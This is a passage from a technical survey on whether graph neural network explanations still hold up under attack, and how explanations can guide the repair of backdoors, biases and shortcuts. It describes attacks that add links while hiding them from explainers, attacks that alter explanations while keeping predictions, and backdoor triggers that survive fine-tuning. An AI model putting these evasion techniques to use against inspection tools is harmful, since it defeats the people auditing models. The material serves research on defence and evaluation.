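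The inspector also has to know which predictions to investigate. Suppose a model classifies 83% of Cora's 2,485 papers correctly, and an attacker then adds links that make 40 of the correct predictions wrong. About 460 predictions are now wrong, fewer than one in ten of them because of the attack. GNNExplainer ranks the links for each prediction but doesn't distinguish the errors caused by the attack from ordinary ones.

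### Predicting which nodes are easy to attack

A defender might prefer to know in advance which nodes an attacker could easily target. GNNExplainer is poorly suited to this because it scores only existing links, and the attacker will add a new one.

Other explanation methods can score absent links. IG-Attack, which Fan and colleagues used for comparison, chooses the links to add by integrated gradients. It produced the target label for 92% of victims on Citeseer, 90% on Cora and 99% on ACM, so these scores are a good guide to which additions would do harm. A defender could run the same calculation on every node and list those whose label changes after one addition. This would simulate the attack, and it could show that a node is vulnerable but not that it is safe, since a better attack might still change its label.

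Some counterfactual explainers now search for edges to add, as well as edges to delete, that would change a prediction. *ATEX-CF* (2026) does this with techniques borrowed from attacks, and *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) also allows changes to node features. The fewer changes it takes to alter a node's prediction, the easier the node is to attack. But *ATEX-CF* aims to improve explanations, and *Beyond Edge Deletion* leaves the connection with robustness to future work.

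Indirect evidence also suggests that signs simpler than explanations could help a defender. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (Li, Geisler and colleagues, 2024) attacked explanations while keeping the predicted labels the same. The attack changed the model's probabilities less for nodes with many links and for nodes whose predictions were already very confident. A defender can check both properties without an explainer. However, the result may not carry over to attacks that try to change labels. Nettack was similarly successful on nodes with few and many links, but this doesn't show that both are equally easy to attack, because it could add more links to the better-connected nodes.

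### Attacks that also evade the explainer

An attacker who expects an inspection must add links that influence the prediction but that the explainer does not rank high, and these two aims conflict. Fan and colleagues built GEAttack, an attack that pursues both aims with full knowledge of the model and the explainer. It produced the target label for every victim on all three datasets.

GEAttack's success at hiding its added links varied by dataset. On ACM, GNNExplainer's NDCG fell from 0.47 for Nettack's links to 0.24 for GEAttack's. On Citeseer it fell only from 0.38 to 0.36, and on Cora it stayed at 0.36. This may be because links are harder to hide in small neighbourhoods. If a neighbourhood has only 15 links, even the lowest-ranked one is in the top 15. ACM's nodes have 8.7 links on average and Cora's have 4.1. PGExplainer was worse than GNNExplainer at finding added links, even Nettack's.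 On Citeseer, its NDCG was 0.23 for Nettack's links and 0.16 for GEAttack's.

The conflict between attacking successfully and hiding from the explainer also gives the defender some protection. On Cora, when Fan and colleagues put more weight on hiding, the attack's success eventually fell from 100% to 95%. A cruder attack that avoided nodes in the original explanation hid no better than FGA-T on Citeseer and Cora. The seven-metric backdoor detector lost some but not all of its accuracy against triggers trained to escape GNNExplainer. An informed attacker can make explanations less useful, but these experiments do not show that the attacker can make them useless.

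### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

An attacker may also want to change the explanation without changing the prediction. Suppose a model flags a social network user as malicious because of links to other malicious users. The user befriends several ordinary people and remains flagged, but the explainer now marks those friendships as the reason. An investigator who trusts the explanation would investigate the ordinary people instead of the malicious users.

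Li, Pang and colleagues measured how much of an explanation such an attack can replace (*Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, 2024). The attack could change only a few links, two in the main results, and had to keep the prediction correct and leave every link in the original explanation in place. The table shows the share of those links that the explainer no longer marked, for a large network of products and for the MUTAG molecules. GSAT is the self-explainable design from the section on misreporting, used here as an explainer.

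| Explainer | Products, random changes | Products, deliberate changes | MUTAG, random changes | MUTAG, deliberate changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 21% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| PGExplainer | 8% | 36% | 45% | 65% |
| GSAT | 12% | 32% | 26% | 70% |

The altered graphs also misled four explainers that the attack had not targeted, including CAM. Their explanations lost 25% to 55% of their original links, compared with 3% to 25% for random changes. Agreement between explainers is therefore weaker evidence when an attacker may have altered the graph. The alterations did not stand out either, since every altered graph was more than 95% similar to the original on two standard measures.

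The figures for GNNExplainer need a correction because its explanations vary between runs even without an attack. In *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) ran it five times on unaltered graphs. Depending on the dataset, 37% to 77% of the marked links differed between two runs. These datasets differ from those in the table, but a loss of 42% or 65% is clearly not all due to the attack. The difference between the losses under attack and under random changes, about 21 points on the product network and 30 on MUTAG, is a better estimate of the attack's effect. PGExplainer and GSAT are more stable, so their results are stronger evidence of fragility.

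Li, Geisler and colleagues instead measured whether explanations became less accurate, using synthetic graphs with a planted explanation. Their accuracy score is the number of links shared by the planted explanation and the explainer's output, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Their attack, designed against PGExplainer, changed between three and seven links on average and left the predicted label the same for at least 99.8% of nodes. PGExplainer's score fell on all seven graphs, including from 0.68 to 0.50 on the smallest. Changing 15 links at random across the whole graph had almost no effect.

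They then gave the altered graphs to other explainers. The next table shows one run on a graph of about 300 nodes. The last row gives the results for an explainer that marks links at random.

| Explainer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.65 | 0.35 | 46% |
| GNNExplainer | 0.71 | 0.40 | 44% |
| GradCAM | 0.71 | 0.40 | 44% |
| GNN-LRP | 0.71 | 0.39 | 45% |
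| SubgraphX | 0.53 | 0.38 | 30% |
| Random | 0.17 | 0.10 | 44% |

The last row casts serious doubt on the usual reading of these results. An attacker can't fool an explainer that ignores the model, yet its score fell as much as GNNExplainer's. This is probably because every explainer had to mark the top quarter of the links. Suppose a neighbourhood has 24 links and the planted explanation is six of them. A perfect explainer marks those six and scores 1. If the attacker's links connect the node to a further part of the graph and its neighbourhood grows to 40 links, the explainer has to mark ten, so its score falls to 0.6 even if it marks all six correct ones.

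This effect does not account for the whole fall. On the other five graphs in this comparison, GNNExplainer's relative fall was 5 to 20 percentage points larger than the random explainer's. But the raw figures overstate the harm to the explainers themselves. The random changes were not a fair control either, because most were probably too far from the node to affect its neighbourhood. Random changes close to the node did lower accuracy drastically, but they also changed the labels of 16% to 27% of nodes.

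### When a changed explanation is correct

Both studies treat a large change in the explanation as a failure of the explainer. That is correct only if the model still reaches its prediction in the same way. In the example of the flagged user, the model might now be partly basing its prediction on the new friendships. The explainer would then be right to mark them, and the fault would be in the model.

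Li, Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small changes which preserve the prediction very likely also preserve what the model has learned to use. Their results give some reason to doubt this. Although the predicted label stayed the same, its probability moved by 0.09 to 0.16 on average, so the altered links clearly affected the model.

When an attack changes an explanation, deleting links from the altered graph can show whether the explainer failed or the model now relies on different links. If deleting the links in the old explanation still changes the prediction and deleting those in the new one does not, the new explanation is wrong. If the reverse is true, the explainer has correctly reported a change in the links the model relies on. The overlap between the old and new explanations cannot distinguish these cases.

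### Explainers with a proven bound

The 2025 paper by Li, Pang and colleagues replies to the fragility results with XGNNCert, a method that limits how much a given number of changed links can alter an explanation. It covers graph classification and works with any explainer that scores links:

1. A fixed rule assigns every possible pair of nodes to one of $T$ groups, with $T = 70$ by default.
2. For each group, XGNNCert builds a subgraph from the real links in that group. It then adds every possible link, real or not, from about 30% of the other groups.
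3. The GNN classifies each of the 70 subgraphs, and the most common label wins.
4. The explainer scores the links in each subgraph that received the winning label. A link gets a vote whenever it is among the highest-scoring ones, and the $k$ real links with the most votes form the explanation.

Each pair of nodes belongs to one group, so adding or removing a link affects only one subgraph. So one change can remove at most one vote from a link in the explanation and add at most one to a rival link. After $M$ changes, the gap between them shrinks by at most $2M$ votes.

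Suppose the explanation has five links and the defender wants at least two of them to survive. At least two will survive unless four outside links overtake the second-ranked link in the explanation. If that link has 18 votes and the fourth-ranked outside link has 5, the gap is 13. Six changes can close it by at most 12, so the guarantee holds for six changes. The same reasoning applies to the votes for the label. If the winning label leads by 50 votes to 20, it can withstand at least 14 changes. The overall limit is the smaller of the two, which is six.

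In the paper's main example, which uses graphs containing a planted "house", the explanation was guaranteed to keep at least two of the five correct links after an average of 6.2 changes to the graph. That is a lot of tampering for graphs that average only 15.6 links, but the guarantee is weak because the other three links in the explanation could all be wrong.

The next table shows the loss of accuracy without an attack, using PGExplainer. Accuracy is the share of marked links that are correct. The last two columns show the share of marked links that changed when the 2024 attack altered two links. V-InfoR is an earlier explainer designed to resist corrupted graphs, but it has no proof that it does.

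| Dataset | PGExplainer accuracy | XGNNCert accuracy | Links changed by attack, V-InfoR | Links changed by attack, XGNNCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.74 | 0.73 | 48% | 7% |
| Diamond | 0.75 | 0.73 | 73% | 0% |
| Wheel | 0.63 | 0.57 | 65% | 4% |
| Benzene | 0.55 | 0.47 | 84% | 1% |
| Fluoride–carbonyl | 0.53 | 0.37 | 63% | 1% |

XGNNCert is far more stable than V-InfoR. It loses little accuracy on the synthetic graphs in the first three rows. It loses more on the two sets of molecules, where most of the links it marks are wrong. The guarantee is only that an explanation stays the same, so a wrong explanation can be as secure as a right one. It also assumes that the attacker does not delete links from the explanation itself, on the grounds that an inspector would easily notice.

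The design also raises a doubt about what the explanations describe. An average house graph has 15.6 links divided among 70 groups, so about 56 groups have none. The subgraphs for those groups would be the same if the graph had no links. Most votes on the label can therefore depend only on the nodes and their features, and a model that makes little use of links is hard to attack by changing them. The paper does not discuss this, and its results do not show how much of the stability comes from the model's limited use of links.

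The method also needs 70 explanations instead of one, though these can be computed in parallel. Memory is a harder limit, because the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of nodes. For a graph of 10,000 nodes, the 70 subgraphs would contain about a billion links in total. Node classification would need a different way of dividing the graph, which Li and colleagues leave to future work.

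XGNNCert guarantees that the label cannot change while the attacker stays within the limit, so an inspector has no wrong prediction to investigate. If the label does change, the attacker has exceeded the limit and the guarantee no longer covers the explanation. XGNNCert can therefore, at least in principle, prevent an attacker from misleading whoever investigates the flagged user, but it does not guarantee that an explainer will find the link behind a successful attack. Its protection of the label should extend to a model with a backdoor if the trigger consists only of changed links and stays within the limit, though the paper does not test this.

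### What test would settle the dispute

Recent work does not yet show whether explanations still help when an attacker alters the graph. *Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026) tests interpretable GNNs on perturbed graphs but reports only how well they classify nodes, not whether their explanations remain reliable. One of them, DIR, had a balanced accuracy of 64.6% on Citeseer at a perturbation ratio of 0.1 and 65.1% at 0.5. DIR is also one of the designs that produced degenerate explanations even without an attacker, so stable predictions are not evidence that explanations are reliable.

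A test of explainers as inspection tools should mix ordinary errors with successful attacks and not tell inspectors which is which. The attacker should know the explainer and prepare for it, have only one or two changes to make, and sometimes make them away from the victim. Inspectors would check links in the explainer's order, in random order, starting with the victim's own links, or starting with links between dissimilar nodes. If the explainer's order took clearly fewer checks to find each added link than the other three, the optimists would be right. If one of the simpler orders did as well, the explainer would be unnecessary for this purpose.

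Attacks that preserve the prediction need a separate test. Researchers would alter links near a node without changing its predicted label, then delete the links marked by the old and new explanations in turn to see which set the model now depends on. As controls, they would need to repeat this with random changes in the same neighbourhood and with several runs of the explainer on the unaltered graph. Explainers would be untrustworthy under attack if they often marked links the model did not need, and did so more often than in either control.

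## Whether an explanation's finding can guide a repair

Repairing a defect that an explanation exposes can mean changing the input, the training data, the model's weights or the training objective. Deleting the links that an explainer marks, as in E-SAGE and the REFEREE experiment, changes only the input and leaves the defect in the model.

### Deleting the training nodes behind a bias

BIND traces bias to the training data by estimating, for each training node, how much the gap between two groups' predictions would change if the model had been trained without that node. Dong and colleagues measure this gap, $\Gamma$, with the same Wasserstein-1 distance as REFEREE, because deleting one training node rarely changes any predicted label but slightly shifts the probabilities.

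The direct way to find a node's effect is to delete it, retrain the GNN and measure the gap again, which would take far too long for thousands of nodes. BIND instead uses an influence function, which estimates the result of retraining from the finished model. It treats deletion as the end of a gradual process in which the node's share of the training loss falls from $1/m$ to zero, where $m$ is the number of training nodes. Reducing node $i$'s share by $\epsilon$ moves the model's weights $\hat W$ at the rate

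$$\frac{d\hat W}{d\epsilon} = H^{-1}\big(\nabla L_i + \nabla \tilde L_i\big)$$

Here $L_i$ is the node's own loss, $\tilde L_i$ is a correction for its neighbours, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves around $\hat W$. The estimated change in the gap after deletion is then

$$\Delta\Gamma_i \approx \frac{1}{m}\,(\nabla\Gamma)^\top\,\frac{d\hat W}{d\epsilon}$$

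For example, suppose a model with a single weight learns the average of the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which is 4, by minimising half the mean squared error. The gradient of the last value's loss is 4 − 10 = −6, $H$ is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 1/5, so the influence function predicts that deleting the 10 will change the average by −1.2. The true change is −1.5. The error shrinks as the training set grows, because each value then has less effect on the average.

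In this example, deleting the 10 leaves the other four values as they were. In a graph, deleting a node also changes what its neighbours compute. In the five-node graph from the introduction, D's number after one layer is the average of C, D and E, which is 4. Deleting C raises it to 6, so D's loss changes even though D is still in the training data. BIND's correction adds up these changes over the other training nodes in node $i$'s computation graph:

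$$\tilde L_i = \sum_{j \ne i}\big[L_j(G) - L_j(G \setminus i)\big]$$

The estimates became less accurate when Dong and colleagues left this term out. With the term included, BIND was more than 450 times faster than retraining on four datasets, and its estimates had a correlation above 0.9 with the true changes. The test used sets of nodes with large estimated effects, so it is less informative about nodes with small ones. The paper's definition of $\Delta\Gamma$ conflicts with the minus sign in the last step of the estimate and with the description of the nodes to delete as those with the largest positive influence.

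Dong and colleagues then deleted the most harmful training nodes and trained a new model. The table shows the results of deleting 10% of the training nodes. The sensitive attribute is race in the first two datasets and region in the two samples of the Pokec social network. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | $\Delta_{SP}$ before | $\Delta_{SP}$ after | $\Delta_{EO}$ before | $\Delta_{EO}$ after |
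|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 74.7 | 71.7 | 25.9 | 14.7 | 32.3 | 16.2 |
| Recidivism | 89.8 | 88.5 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Pokec-z | 63.2 | 62.9 | 7.3 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| Pokec-n | 58.5 | 58.8 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Deleting only 1% had a smaller effect, although on Income it reduced $\Delta_{SP}$ to 19.2% without loss of accuracy. BIND is competitive with three methods that reduce bias without explaining it, but not clearly better. For example, NIFTY, one of the three, cut $\Delta_{SP}$ to 1.8% on Recidivism but also cut accuracy to 79.1%.

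The main comparison does not include deleting the same number of randomly chosen nodes, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right ones. The paper also defines $\Gamma$ on the test nodes, and the equal-opportunity version needs their correct labels. If Dong and colleagues used this definition to choose which nodes to delete, they chose them knowing the test answers, as GNNUERS does, and the gaps may shrink less for new people.

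### Filtering out triggered graphs

Backdoors can be repaired in a similar way, by deleting the graphs that an explanation-based detector flags and training a new model on the rest. *No Matter What You Do* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the AIDS molecules against four attacks. The average attack success rate was 97% without a defence, and still 30% after filtering with the explainability score and 19% after filtering with XGBD. For GTA, the attack with tailored triggers, the rates after filtering were 52% and 32%.

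Deleting the flagged graphs fails as a repair because the model can relearn the backdoor from the few that the detector misses. If 80 of 1,600 training graphs contain a trigger and the detector finds 80% of them, 16 remain. Deletion also makes poor use of what the detector has found. RIGBD instead penalizes the model for predicting the attacker's label on flagged nodes, and this worked even when most of the poisoned nodes had not been flagged.

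### Why ordinary fine-tuning is not enough

A company that has bought a finished model may not have its training data. The obvious repair is then fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on clean graphs. In *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested fine-tuning on PROTEINS, a dataset of protein structures, with three GNN designs and the GTA attack. They also tested distillation, in which the backdoored model (the student) learns to match a fine-tuned copy of itself (the teacher). Before any repair, the attack success rate averaged 93.9% and accuracy averaged 74.4%. The table shows the attack success rate after repair, by the share of clean data available.

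| GNN design | Fine-tuning, 5% | Fine-tuning, 20% | Distillation, 5% | Distillation, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 84.4% | 63.4% | 72.5% | 59.2% |
| GAT | 86.0% | 38.9% | 79.5% | 23.5% |
| GIN | 42.5% | 22.9% | 41.1% | 21.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, fine-tuning needs 20% clean data to bring attack success below 25%, but in this table it does so only for GIN. With 5% clean data, fine-tuning also reduced GIN's accuracy to 59.7%.

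Fine-tuning on clean graphs hardly changes the weights that respond to the trigger, because these graphs do not contain the trigger and so those weights have little effect on the loss. Distillation has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues note that the backdoored model and its fine-tuned copy represent clean graphs in almost the same way, so the student can learn little from the difference.

### Recovering a trigger and unlearning it

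GCleaner, the method presented in *No Matter What You Do*, creates a substitute for the missing trigger. It needs the backdoored model and a few clean graphs, and works as follows:

1. GNNExplainer scores the nodes of each clean graph, and GCleaner selects the least important ones.
2. A small generator network replaces these nodes with a new subgraph. The generator trains until different graphs get nearly the same output once they contain its subgraph, as they would with a real trigger.
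3. GCleaner fine-tunes a copy of the model on the clean graphs and freezes it as the teacher.
4. It retrains the backdoored model until adding the recovered subgraph no longer changes the output.

Let $G$ be a clean graph, $G'$ the same graph with the recovered subgraph, and $F$ the model under repair. The loss in the last step is

$$\|F(G') - F(G)\|^2 + \|F(G) - F_{\text{teacher}}(G)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_l \|h_l(G') - h_l(G)\|$$

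where $h_l$ is a heat map of the nodes' importance in layer $l$. GCleaner computes it with Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's node representations by their effect on the predicted class. A model could make the first term zero by giving every graph the same output, so the second term keeps its outputs on clean graphs close to the teacher's. With the first term alone, accuracy on AIDS fell from 97% to 79%, no better than always guessing the larger class.

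GCleaner explains clean graphs, because it has no triggered ones. It uses the explanations to find places where a new subgraph will leave the evidence for the correct label intact. If the prediction changes anyway, the subgraph has outweighed that evidence, as a trigger does. GCleaner therefore doesn't need explainers to mark the planted trigger, which they do inconsistently.

The next table shows averages over the same four attacks, with 3% clean data.

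| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 85.2% | 1.1% | 68.9% | 67.8% |
| COLLAB | 80.4% | 3.2% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| AIDS | 96.9% | 4.9% | 96.9% | 95.4% |
| Fingerprint | 97.8% | 5.5% | 60.9% | 59.8% |

The Bitcoin result is the least convincing. The larger class makes up 72% of that dataset, so even before the repair, the model did worse than always guessing that class would.

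Zhang and colleagues also ran a control, which few studies of repairs do. They placed the generated subgraph at random positions instead of on the nodes that an explainer had ranked lowest. These are the average attack success rates on AIDS after unlearning:

| How GCleaner chose the positions | Attack success after unlearning |
|---|---|
| At random | 20.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 4.9% |
| PGExplainer | 5.6% |
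| SubgraphX | 4.3% |

Using random positions already reduced attack success from 97% to 21%, so most of the repair does not depend on the explainer. But using explanations removed most of the remaining attack success, and all three explainers worked about equally well. This is the best evidence so far that explanations can improve a lasting repair.

Why they help is less clear. The paper suggests that random placement may recover some natural weakness of the model instead of the planted trigger. But by its own similarity measure, the subgraphs recovered at random positions affected the model more like the real trigger than those recovered with GNNExplainer did in three of the four attacks. The paper also does not report clean accuracy for the random control. The tests were probably small, because many of the rates match whole numbers of graphs out of roughly 50 or 60, such as 2.04% (1 of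 49) and 17.54% (10 of 57).

GCleaner's other use of explanations is the heat maps, which serve as a training signal that nobody has to read. Without them, average attack success on the AIDS dataset was 12.0% instead of 4.9%, and accuracy was 90.7% instead of 95.4%. Attack success was 10.9% when GNNExplainer computed the maps, hardly better than leaving them out, and 5.5% with integrated gradients.

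GCleaner requires a guess at the size of the trigger. On the AIDS dataset, a recovered subgraph of one node left attack success at 23%, and the largest size tested reduced accuracy to 81%. A defender who has no clean graphs from the right source can use graphs from another dataset, which gave attack success of 9% to 13% and accuracy of 88% to 93%. An attacker can train the model to give dissimilar outputs to triggered graphs, so that the generator has no common output to find. In the paper's test, this attack could not keep both a high success rate and good accuracy on clean graphs, but Zhang and colleagues concede that unlearning would not completely remove such a backdoor.

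*Fine-tuning is Not Fine* proposes GraphNAD, a method for repairing a backdoored model without recovering the trigger. GraphNAD fine-tunes a teacher model on 3% clean data, then trains the backdoored model to match the teacher's attention maps, which summarise the representations in each layer. It also matches how these maps change from one layer to the next. Zhang and colleagues report that attack success fell below 5% and accuracy fell by no more than 5%.

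If this result holds up, a defender can remove a backdoor without explaining what triggered it. However, the paper shares five authors with *No Matter What You Do*, so neither is an independent check on the other. It is also unclear why the method works. Fine-tuning on 5% clean data left attack success between 42% and 86%, so a teacher fine-tuned on 3% probably still contains much of the backdoor.

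### Fine-tuning a suspect layer

*Declarative Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) links explanations to fine-tuning more directly. Its system, SliceGXQ, lets a user ask which nodes influenced a prediction at a given layer. To explain layer 2 of a three-layer model, for example, SliceGXQ keeps the first two layers and passes their output straight to the model's final classifier. It then searches for a small connected subgraph that preserves the prediction or changes it when removed.

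The demonstration uses YelpChi, a fraud-detection graph. The user asks about a node that the model has misclassified. One node in the explanation, node 239, appears as "benign" at layers 1 and 2 but as "fraud" once layer 3 is included. The user therefore fine-tunes only layer 3, and test accuracy rises from 74.2% to 83.9%.

Yu and colleagues state that this example illustrates the workflow and does not show a causal advantage of fine-tuning layer 3. They did not fine-tune layer 1, layer 2 or the whole model for comparison. Layer 3 is also the last layer, which many people would fine-tune first without any diagnosis. They do not report whether the original node was classified correctly after fine-tuning, or give separate accuracies for fraudulent and benign cases. If fraud is rare, a model can gain overall accuracy by flagging fewer cases as fraud.

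The diagnosis is also uncertain. The classifier was trained on the output of layer 3, so its labels for the output of layers 1 and 2 may mean little. Before returning an explanation, SliceGXQ checks that the shortened model and the full model behave consistently, but Yu and colleagues have not yet measured how often this check rejects an explanation.

### Supervising explanations during training

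A developer can also change the training objective, so that the model is penalised for relying on the wrong nodes. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *GNES*, introduced a framework for this called explanation supervision. It requires reference explanations, in which people have marked the parts of each graph that matter. As *MEGAN* (2022) describes the method, GNES scores node $n$ in layer $l$ by

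$$M_n^{(l)} = \Big\|\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(g\Big(\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial F_n^{(l)}}\Big)\cdot h\big(F_n^{(l)}\big)\Big)\Big\|$$

where $F_n^{(l)}$ is the node's representation, $y_c$ is the score of class $c$, and the functions $g$ and $h$ determine which explainer the formula reproduces. The training loss then includes the average absolute difference between these scores and the reference.

This training targets the explanation, which can improve even if the model still relies on the same information. If a model treats a person's neighbourhood as evidence against approving a loan, the corresponding scores can be negative. ReLU would then set them to zero, and GNES would apply no penalty. *MEGAN* tested a second version that replaces ReLU with the absolute value, which would count such evidence.

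Penalising gradients directly has its own loopholes. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, add up the squared gradients of the irrelevant nodes. Suppose a shortcut node has a gradient of 3 and a relevant node a gradient of 1. If training halves both, the penalty falls from 9 to 2.25, but the shortcut still matters three times as much. Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, avoid this by dividing by the total:

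$$L_e = \frac{\sum_j (1 - e_j)\, s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

Here $s_j$ is the gradient for node $j$, and $e_j$ is 1 if an expert marked the node as relevant and 0 otherwise. In the example, the penalty is 0.9 both before and after the halving.

Both versions have a second loophole. The output can depend entirely on a shortcut feature whose gradient is zero, as in the example that motivated integrated gradients, and then neither penalty applies. Only test data without the shortcut would reveal this dependence.

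Younesian and colleagues did use such data to test their method, XIGL. In ER-color, the model must distinguish two planted patterns, but in the training graphs a coloured node also reveals which pattern is present. In CPatchMNIST, coloured patches reveal the handwritten digit. The test graphs do not have these shortcuts. The table shows test accuracy, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| GNN design | ER-color, ordinary training | ER-color, supervised | CPatchMNIST, ordinary training | CPatchMNIST, supervised |
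|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 60.4 ± 11.4% | 71.2 ± 20.7% | 26.3 ± 12.6% | 30.6 ± 2.9% |
| GIN | 52.9 ± 4.2% | 74.2 ± 21.2% | 0.2 ± 0.1% | 33.4 ± 1.1% |
| GraphSAGE | 56.8 ± 14.2% | 70.5 ± 17.8% | 31.5 ± 6.9% | 30.7 ± 1.9% |
| GAT | 50.9 ± 4.2% | 74.3 ± 18.7% | 22.6 ± 3.9% | 25.3 ± 9.4% |

Supervision helped in seven of the eight cases, but the repair was unreliable. On ER-color, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy averaged 74% with a standard deviation of about 20 points, which suggests that the model still relied on the shortcut in some runs but not in others. On CPatchMNIST, only GIN improved by much, and its starting accuracy was oddly low. If the test colours were truly random, a model that followed only the colours would still be right about 10% of the time. The paper also gives no results for models trained without the shortcuts, so it is unclear how much accuracy supervision could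 have recovered.

The supervised models in this table were given the correct explanation for every training graph. The researchers had planted the shortcut and knew where it was, so no explainer had to find it. In a second experiment, XIGL used the model's own explanations to choose a small share of the graphs (about 110 of 700 on ER-color) for an expert to correct. One strategy picks the graphs whose explanations are most concentrated on a few nodes, since models tend to be overconfident about shortcuts.

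Averaged over the four designs, this strategy, which Younesian and colleagues call the most consistent of those they tested, had an accuracy of 59.3% on ER-color and 28.3% on CPatchMNIST, compared with 59.9% and 28.0% for choosing graphs at random. The experts' corrections may have helped, but using explanations to decide which graphs to correct made practically no difference to accuracy.

Using an explainer's output as the reference without an expert is riskier still. Zhang and colleagues warn that training on explanations of a finished model can amplify its existing biases. If the model relies on a shortcut, a faithful explainer will mark the shortcut, and a new model trained to focus on the marked nodes will rely on the shortcut even more. To repair the defect, someone has to recognise the shortcut and train the model to ignore it.

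The same paper uses this kind of training to rate explainers. It trains one model with an explainer's output as guidance and another without, then compares their accuracy on data that differ from the training data, such as heavier molecules. The explainer's score is the relative gain in accuracy, so an increase from 60% to 66% gives a score of 10%. This measures whether the explainer finds the true causes of the label, which may not be what the model uses. A faithful explanation of a defective model could therefore score below zero.

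### How to test a repair

Testers should check a backdoor repair with new triggers, because a model can learn to ignore the one subgraph used in the repair and still respond to others like it. They should run the attacker's method on graphs that played no part in the repair. They could also let the attacker train new triggers against the repaired model. Such triggers can change the predictions of even a model that never had a backdoor, so testers should compare the results with those for a model trained on clean data. The equivalent test for an accidental shortcut uses data from a source where the shortcut does not hold, and the test for bias uses data on people whose records did not influence the repair.

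Evaluations of a repair should report clean accuracy for each class. On AIDS, where one class makes up 20% of the graphs, a repair that lowered accuracy on that class by 20 points would lower overall accuracy by only four points. The attacker's target class is most at risk, because unlearning a trigger can also remove normal evidence for that class. GCleaner did lower accuracy somewhat on the target class.

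A repair can also harm groups it was not designed to help. Deleting training nodes to narrow a gap between the sexes could widen one between races, or narrow the first gap only by making predictions worse for everyone. Testers should therefore report the accuracy and approval rate of every group before and after the repair. BIND's published results include $\Delta_{SP}$ and $\Delta_{EO}$ for one attribute per dataset, which is not enough to rule out either problem.

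Finally, the test needs a control repair made without the explanation. It should use the same clean data, number of deletions and amount of training, but with changes chosen at random or by a simple rule, such as deleting links between dissimilar nodes. A second control could use a deliberately wrong explanation. If either control works as well as the repair guided by the real explanation, the explanation added nothing to the repair, even if it helped someone notice the defect.

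Such comparisons need enough test graphs to detect a realistic difference. With 50 triggered graphs per condition, a comparison can distinguish an attack success rate of 5% from one of 20%, but not reliably from one of 10%.
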